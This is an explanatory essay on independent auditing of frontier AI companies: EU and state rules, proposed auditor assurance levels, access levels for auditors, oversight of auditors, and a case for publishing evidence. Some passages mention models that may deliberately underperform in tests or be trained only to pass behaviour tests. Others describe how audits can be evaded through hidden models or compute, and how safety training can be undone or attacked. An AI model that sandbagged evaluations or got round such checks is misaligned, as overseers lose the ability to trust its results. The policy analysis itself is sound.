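The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that commits them to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models. They can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

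The company chooses and pays the evaluator. The EU's AI Office gets the full results, and the public gets summaries where they are needed to deal with the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 200 times the largest single fine in Illinois. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

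Europe has more experience with audits of large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, with confidential parts removed. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover. The act covers auditor independence in much more detail than the White House accord does. For instance, an audit firm can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result.

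The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the areas where regulators suspected a violation. An auditor may have good reasons to stay out of an ongoing investigation, but a legislature that copies the European rules on independence would also have to say whether auditors may decline to give an opinion.

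### A standards body and the federal bills

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create such a body.

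A body like this could avoid the main weakness of the accord and the Illinois law, because it, not the company, would choose the tester. But FINRA's strength comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and a federal agency approves its rules. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it depends little on any one of them. If six AI companies shared the costs of a voluntary body equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget and could leave after a bad result.

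Musk instead suggested that AI companies test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wanted "three or four" Chinese companies to join. Rivals have skills that most auditors lack and no reason to go easy on each other. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find, and each company would have to show its competitors an unreleased model.

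The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports it, while Anthropic has been showing legislators its own bill. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced in the next one.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants agreed measurement methods, a way to report failed checks to the people affected, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear responsibilities. Otherwise, she said, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". The Illinois law has some of this, since its audit reports go to the attorney general, but it only requires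 the auditor to recommend improvements. Measurement may be the hardest part. Bogen and two colleagues write in the center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Audits take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A hypothetical $2 million fee would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. Illinois addresses this by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from the audit, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model without having to be audited, although it would still have to report serious incidents. Desai worries that smaller developers outside the frontier could be shut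 out of the market if customers come to expect expensive assessments. She wants requirements that match the risk.

Others fear that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. The accord gives this fear some support, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and draw up the standards, which their own auditors may then apply. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant calls Anthropic's bill "a bad joke". He quotes Politico's report that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

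Anthropic didn't invent these figures, which match those in California's SB 53, but its bill uses them differently. SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a company has to plan for and write about, while Anthropic's bill would use them to decide when the government may step in. Setting them too high does much more harm in Anthropic's bill. It would be better to let others write the standards, as California intends with its working groups, though the companies will presumably have seats in those too. A company's support for a law doesn't prove that the law is weak. OpenAI, for example, already has outside evaluators, so it would lose little if the FRONTIER Act made its rivals admit them too.

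The Trump administration objects to state laws as such. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against a set of state requirements that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as inconsistent and costly. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

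The complaint about inconsistency applies less to these laws than to state AI laws in general. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical in all three states, apart from the audit. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois has also applied the federal argument to its own cities. Its act overrides local AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so Chicago probably couldn't copy New York City's hiring law.

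An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. The administration has proposed a national framework that would override state laws without creating any new regulators, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted it before January 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit report.

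## A proposed auditing profession and the case for publishing the evidence instead

Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law explains in detail what a thorough audit involves. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, had tried to do that. It proposes a profession of auditors who would check the companies' safety and security claims against confidential information and publish conclusions that everyone else could rely on. In September, METR's Ajeya Cotra argued that auditing should come later, because the companies' claims are still too vague to check and outsiders first need to see far more of the evidence.

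### Why publishing might not be enough

Brundage and colleagues think that public information alone can't justify trust in a frontier AI company, partly because some of the most important facts are rightly confidential. A full description of how a company detects questions about biological weapons would help people evade detection. Even when the facts are public, most readers can't interpret them. A hospital that sees a table of safety scores can't easily tell whether the tests were hard enough, or which results the company left out.

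They expect the problem to get worse. Companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, where customers can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards as more criminals and governments misuse AI. More capable models may also deliberately underperform in tests. Financial auditors already deal with similar secrecy by reading a company's private accounts and publishing an opinion on them.

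The proposal covers whole companies because an auditor who examines only one product can misjudge the overall danger. The auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the company's engineers use a version that doesn't refuse and can change the company's own systems. Or the public service might be well protected but the model's weights poorly guarded, so a thief could copy them and run the model without any filters. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors.

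### The four AI Assurance Levels

Since audits differ so much in depth, each would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence it justifies. The costs below are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026:

| Level | Length | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
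| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors test several versions of one AI system. They can switch off its safety filters and read the reasoning it writes before answering. They also see an overview of its safeguards and interview a few key people. They take most of what the company tells them at face value, including its account of how it trained the model. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It would miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, models the company didn't mention, and deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields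 wouldn't call this an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors also see some of the model's inner workings, samples of training records, records of computing power, minutes of safety decisions and reports of past incidents. They interview staff from several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that customers are getting the model that they audited. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. That leaves a lot of room for error. If a company has run 200 safety tests and misreported four of them, an auditor who repeats 20 at random will miss all four with a probability of

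$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{179}{199}\times\frac{178}{198}\times\frac{177}{197}\approx 0.65$$

Repeating 100 of the tests would cut this to about 6%, at five times the work.

AAL-3 auditors stay for years, and someone other than the company must pay them. They have full access to every model and to the training data, can examine any decision, and can read internal messages about safety as staff write them. They also try to account for all of the company's computing power, because training an undisclosed model would use some of it. The records for this must be very complete. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 97% of their use over a year, the missing 3% is about 1.1 million chip-days, enough to run 18,000 chips for two months. Auditors at this level still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent, so a company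 could fool them by tampering with the equipment or colluding with others.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and think that the United States and China might need it to check each other's promises about AI. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Wherever possible, the auditors would rely on tools like the signed audits on sealed hardware instead of the company's word. They could still miss a method of cheating that nobody had thought of, or one that used an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

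In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at best very difficult and AAL-4 not yet possible. For the later dates in the table, they assumed that large investments would begin soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their forecast for AAL-2 now looks a little optimistic. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included the kinds of records and interviews that belong to AAL-2, but METR didn't test the unreleased models. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look more like AAL-1.

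At every level, a conclusion would lapse if the company changed something the conclusion depended on, such as the model or its filters. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. An auditor who asked for a particular file and didn't get it is better placed to make that assumption than a buyer who sees only that a company is silent.

### What testing from outside misses

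The higher levels depend on the idea that auditors who see more will find more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why this should be true of AI. (Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which gains if evaluators get better access.) They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor enters questions and reads the answers, as a customer does.
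- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some of what happens inside, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the code, training data, documents and internal test results.

Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. A model might misbehave only when a request contains three particular words in a particular order. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{12}$ such sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right one. White-box testers can narrow the search by calculating which changes to a request would push the model towards a bad answer. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two older closed models, began this way. Researchers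 developed them on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that they also worked on the closed ones.

White-box auditors can also find out whether a company has removed a dangerous ability from a model or only trained the model not to use it. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. By trying this, auditors can learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, which they can't learn from black-box tests.

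White-box access could also help auditors check claims about bias. A black-box tester who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics can only collect answers and compare them, as OpenAI did for its political-bias figure. A tester with white-box access could check whether the model's internal state represents the user as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the model can't tailor its answers to the user's politics, which is stronger evidence than any number of balanced answers. But methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect, so an auditor might miss a signal that is there.

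Outside-the-box access matters most for claims about training data. Researchers who examined widely used image datasets found previously overlooked child sexual abuse material, which nobody could have established just by using the finished models. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows which questions an auditor will ask can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

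*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works whatever the system's design, and carries less risk than deeper access. ORCAA's audit of HireVue relied on documents and conversations, so it did not meet that minimum.

Companies worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on a model remotely without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room at the company. The on-site option is similar to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Remote access is harder to set up because it must be both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit, and researchers were still working on this in 2024.

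### Who would check the auditors

A careless auditor can publish the same favourable conclusion as a careful one, so someone has to check auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a private non-profit so that it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would have to approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could fine bad auditors or revoke their accreditation. To make it harder for one government or industry to control the body, several governments could appoint board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

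Some evidence suggests that this kind of oversight works. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other industries. In one study, financial auditors whom the American board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't. In another, the board's inspections drove some of the weaker auditors out of the market.

Accreditation would come in tiers, with a basic qualification and extra ones for specialities such as biosecurity. People without it could still do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor, and Brundage and colleagues hope to train many academics this way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and evidence from food inspection suggests that training can make such work more consistent. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions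 disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for compulsory licences is much weaker, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, so Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body.

Rules on changing jobs are harder to get right. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people moving between an AI company and its auditor. But many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and often still own shares. Under the proposed compromise, a recent employee could do a specific technical job on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose theirs.

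AEF-1, an early attempt at such rules by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars them from accepting payment that depends on the result. But according to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be considering a well-paid offer from a company while deciding what to write about it. METR disclosed a declined offer in its report on Anthropic, but the public shouldn't have to rely on evaluators to volunteer this information. A clause on job offers would fix that gap fairly easily. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. No disclosure rule could do so while the company decides who gets access.

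### A clearinghouse and a larger part for outsiders

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so that companies would not choose their own. This arrangement resembles the new rules in the Gujarat trial.

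They exaggerate when they write that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Common Sense Media, for example, tested ChatGPT for Teens without needing anyone's permission. But the statement is close to true of claims that depend on internal evidence, which are the claims an auditor would be needed to check.

The plan has two weak points. Paying the fee would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also answer to the government, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A president could pressure the clearinghouse to send an unusually harsh auditor to an AI company they disliked, or to spare one they favoured.

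Raji and colleagues had designed a broader system four years earlier. (Raji had repeated the Gender Shades test, and co-author Daniel Ho had re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades.) The group noticed that people who had no contract with the companies had uncovered some of the worst failures of AI, while most proposed laws concentrated on audits that companies would run or pay for. They argue that an audit may be no better than a company auditing itself if the company chooses, pays and limits the auditor, and little is required after the audit.

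| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Clearinghouse | *Outsider Oversight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Undecided, but standard contracts should discourage shopping around | The clearinghouse | Preferably a regulator or accrediting body |
| Who pays | Undecided, but not the company from AAL-3 upwards | AI companies that opt in | Preferably a central fund |
| Who can audit | Accredited organisations and their subcontractors | Accredited firms | Also campaign groups, journalists and law firms, if accredited |
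| Who checks the auditors | A non-profit with government backing | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | A public or independent oversight board |

Under the proposal, anyone could report harm to a national database, and regulators would use the reports to decide which systems to audit. This has worked elsewhere; complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people can't complain about software they don't know about, as New York City found. Raji and colleagues note that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are also less likely to report some kinds of problem, so the database's operators would have to seek out their complaints.

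Accredited outsiders would then get supervised access to the system. NIST already tests face recognition software without seeing the model, because companies run it through an interface that NIST provides. In each audit, auditors would investigate a precise question, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule of US housing law, because "Is there bias?" is too vague. Every result would go into a registry, at least in summary, so that a company couldn't withhold an unfavorable report or, as HireVue did, make readers sign an agreement before opening it.

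The design requires more of companies than the other two do, and many would resist giving a journalist access to an unreleased model. The design probably suits hiring software and advertising better than frontier models, where a leak could do serious harm.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

All three designs assume that companies make claims an auditor can check. Cotra says that they don't do so for one of the most serious risks, humans losing control of AI. If a company says its safeguards make this very unlikely, an auditor needs to know how unlikely, over what period, and what measurement would show the claim was wrong. Researchers don't yet have settled answers. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behavior, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

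Under these conditions an audit could make matters worse, because it would give a vague statement the authority of a professional opinion. Better access wouldn't help much, because an AAL-4 auditor could be certain that a company had reported its test scores honestly and still not know whether the tests measured the danger.

Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists. They would pick an important question about risk, look for evidence inside the companies, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying about what they had found, but they could judge for themselves what it meant. She gives three reasons for this:

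1. **Companies would learn from each other.** They find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so public reports are the main way in which one company's safety researchers learn what another's are doing. Present reports are too thin to copy from. More detail would let a second company try a method on its own models and see whether it works there, which is how an industry could arrive at common standards.
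2. **Outsiders could take part in setting those standards.** Scientists who don't work for an AI company would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than its employees do if development goes faster. They would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. At the moment they know too little to argue their case.
3. **Readers could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator visits a company and comes out with only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the work was any good. Published evidence and methods would show which evaluators are competent, and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

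The third reason is a good answer to the problem that Brundage and colleagues want an oversight board to solve, and publishing the evidence could start to help years before anyone sets up a board. It would also open evaluators to scrutiny, including Cotra's own employer, METR. She admits that METR hasn't fully met the standard, since its August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code.

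Cotra's objection doesn't apply to every claim, however. "We ran these tests before release" and "we spend this share of our computing power on safety" are precise enough to verify today, and customers care whether they are true. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assess risks themselves, using their own measures, which is close to what Cotra is asking for. They accept part of her argument too. They write that their plan depends on transparency rules that would make companies publish claims worth checking, and that existing laws contain few real safety standards for an auditor to apply.

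### Trade secrets, dangerous information and too few experts

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle to Cotra's plan. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a norm of openness wouldn't by itself have persuaded the company to publish it. Without auditors, the public wouldn't have had METR's opinion of that evidence either.

Her first reason also requires companies to publish enough for a rival to copy. They may agree to this for a system that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour, because a rival that copies it doesn't get a better model. They are less likely to agree when a safety measure, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model a better product.

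But companies can easily use "trade secret" as an excuse to withhold evidence. Raji and colleagues point out that every audit system they studied gives auditors access to confidential information. That is a good reply to a company that won't let auditors in, but it doesn't help readers if the auditors can't then show them the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want an arbitrator, and eventually the oversight body, to settle disputes about redactions, whereas at Anthropic the company made the final decision.

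The case for auditors is strongest when the evidence is dangerous. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers write questions that an expert could answer, along with the answers. Publishing these would let anyone check the test, but might also help someone make the weapon. A second auditor could repeat the work in private instead. Cotra's argument is about loss of control, where this problem is less common. A delay before publication would deal with many of the cases that do arise. The American accounting board, for example, doesn't publish certain defects it finds in an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

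The shortage of experts is a problem for both plans. If continuous audits took 20 people at each of ten companies, they would need 200 people, most of a field that has only a few hundred full-time staff. Publishing would spread the work, since a professor in another country could review a published analysis without a contract or a security check, and newcomers could learn from it. But someone still has to gather the evidence inside the company, and that requires the same scarce experts. Publishing also doesn't guarantee readers. IntelliVision's results, for example, were neglected even though they were on NIST's website.

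The two plans conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Companies and evaluators could publish whatever is neither dangerous nor a real trade secret, and auditors could spend their limited time on the rest. An auditor would then have to explain what kind of evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, as METR did. The hard part is deciding what counts as a real trade secret, and companies shouldn't decide that alone.

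### The harms that most affect people

Neither plan does much for a woman unfairly rejected by hiring software. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's hiring law, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. According to the National Academies, Givens, who heads the center, had earlier used the same law to show the need for better measurement. Advocates had asked why the law required no audit for discrimination against disabled people.

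Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They don't name discrimination. An auditor might treat it as unintended behaviour, but that category is meant for failures that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, and discrimination often does modest harm to each of many people.

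To test their list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. This is weaker support than it seems, because the database depends on someone noticing a harm and so will miss most unfair treatment by software. At pymetrics, for example, no single rejection looked unusual, and researchers found the pattern only by analysing the records together.

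The proposal also covers only companies that develop frontier models. It would exclude a vendor that builds hiring software on someone else's model, even though the vendor decides how to score applicants. Brundage and colleagues accept that particular uses of AI need their own checks, and say readers could adopt their plan with a different list of risks. But auditors are scarce, and if laws and funding concentrate on catastrophic risks, the few auditors who exist will presumably work on those.

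The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) arranges assessments on a scale from exploratory, where the assessor looks for any harm, to specific, where the assessor answers a set question such as "is the impact ratio above 0.80?" Others can check the answer to a specific question, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure. An exploratory assessment might, particularly if the people affected help to plan it, but two assessors could reach quite different findings. It makes sense to explore first and then design specific tests for any harms found.

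Of the three auditing designs, *Outsider Oversight* is best suited to discrimination, because the people affected could report a problem and an accredited group representing them could investigate it. Cotra's principle would also help if companies applied it beyond loss of control. If a vendor published its selection rates for every position, merging small groups to protect applicants' privacy, anyone could look for the gaps that pymetrics's pooled figures hid.
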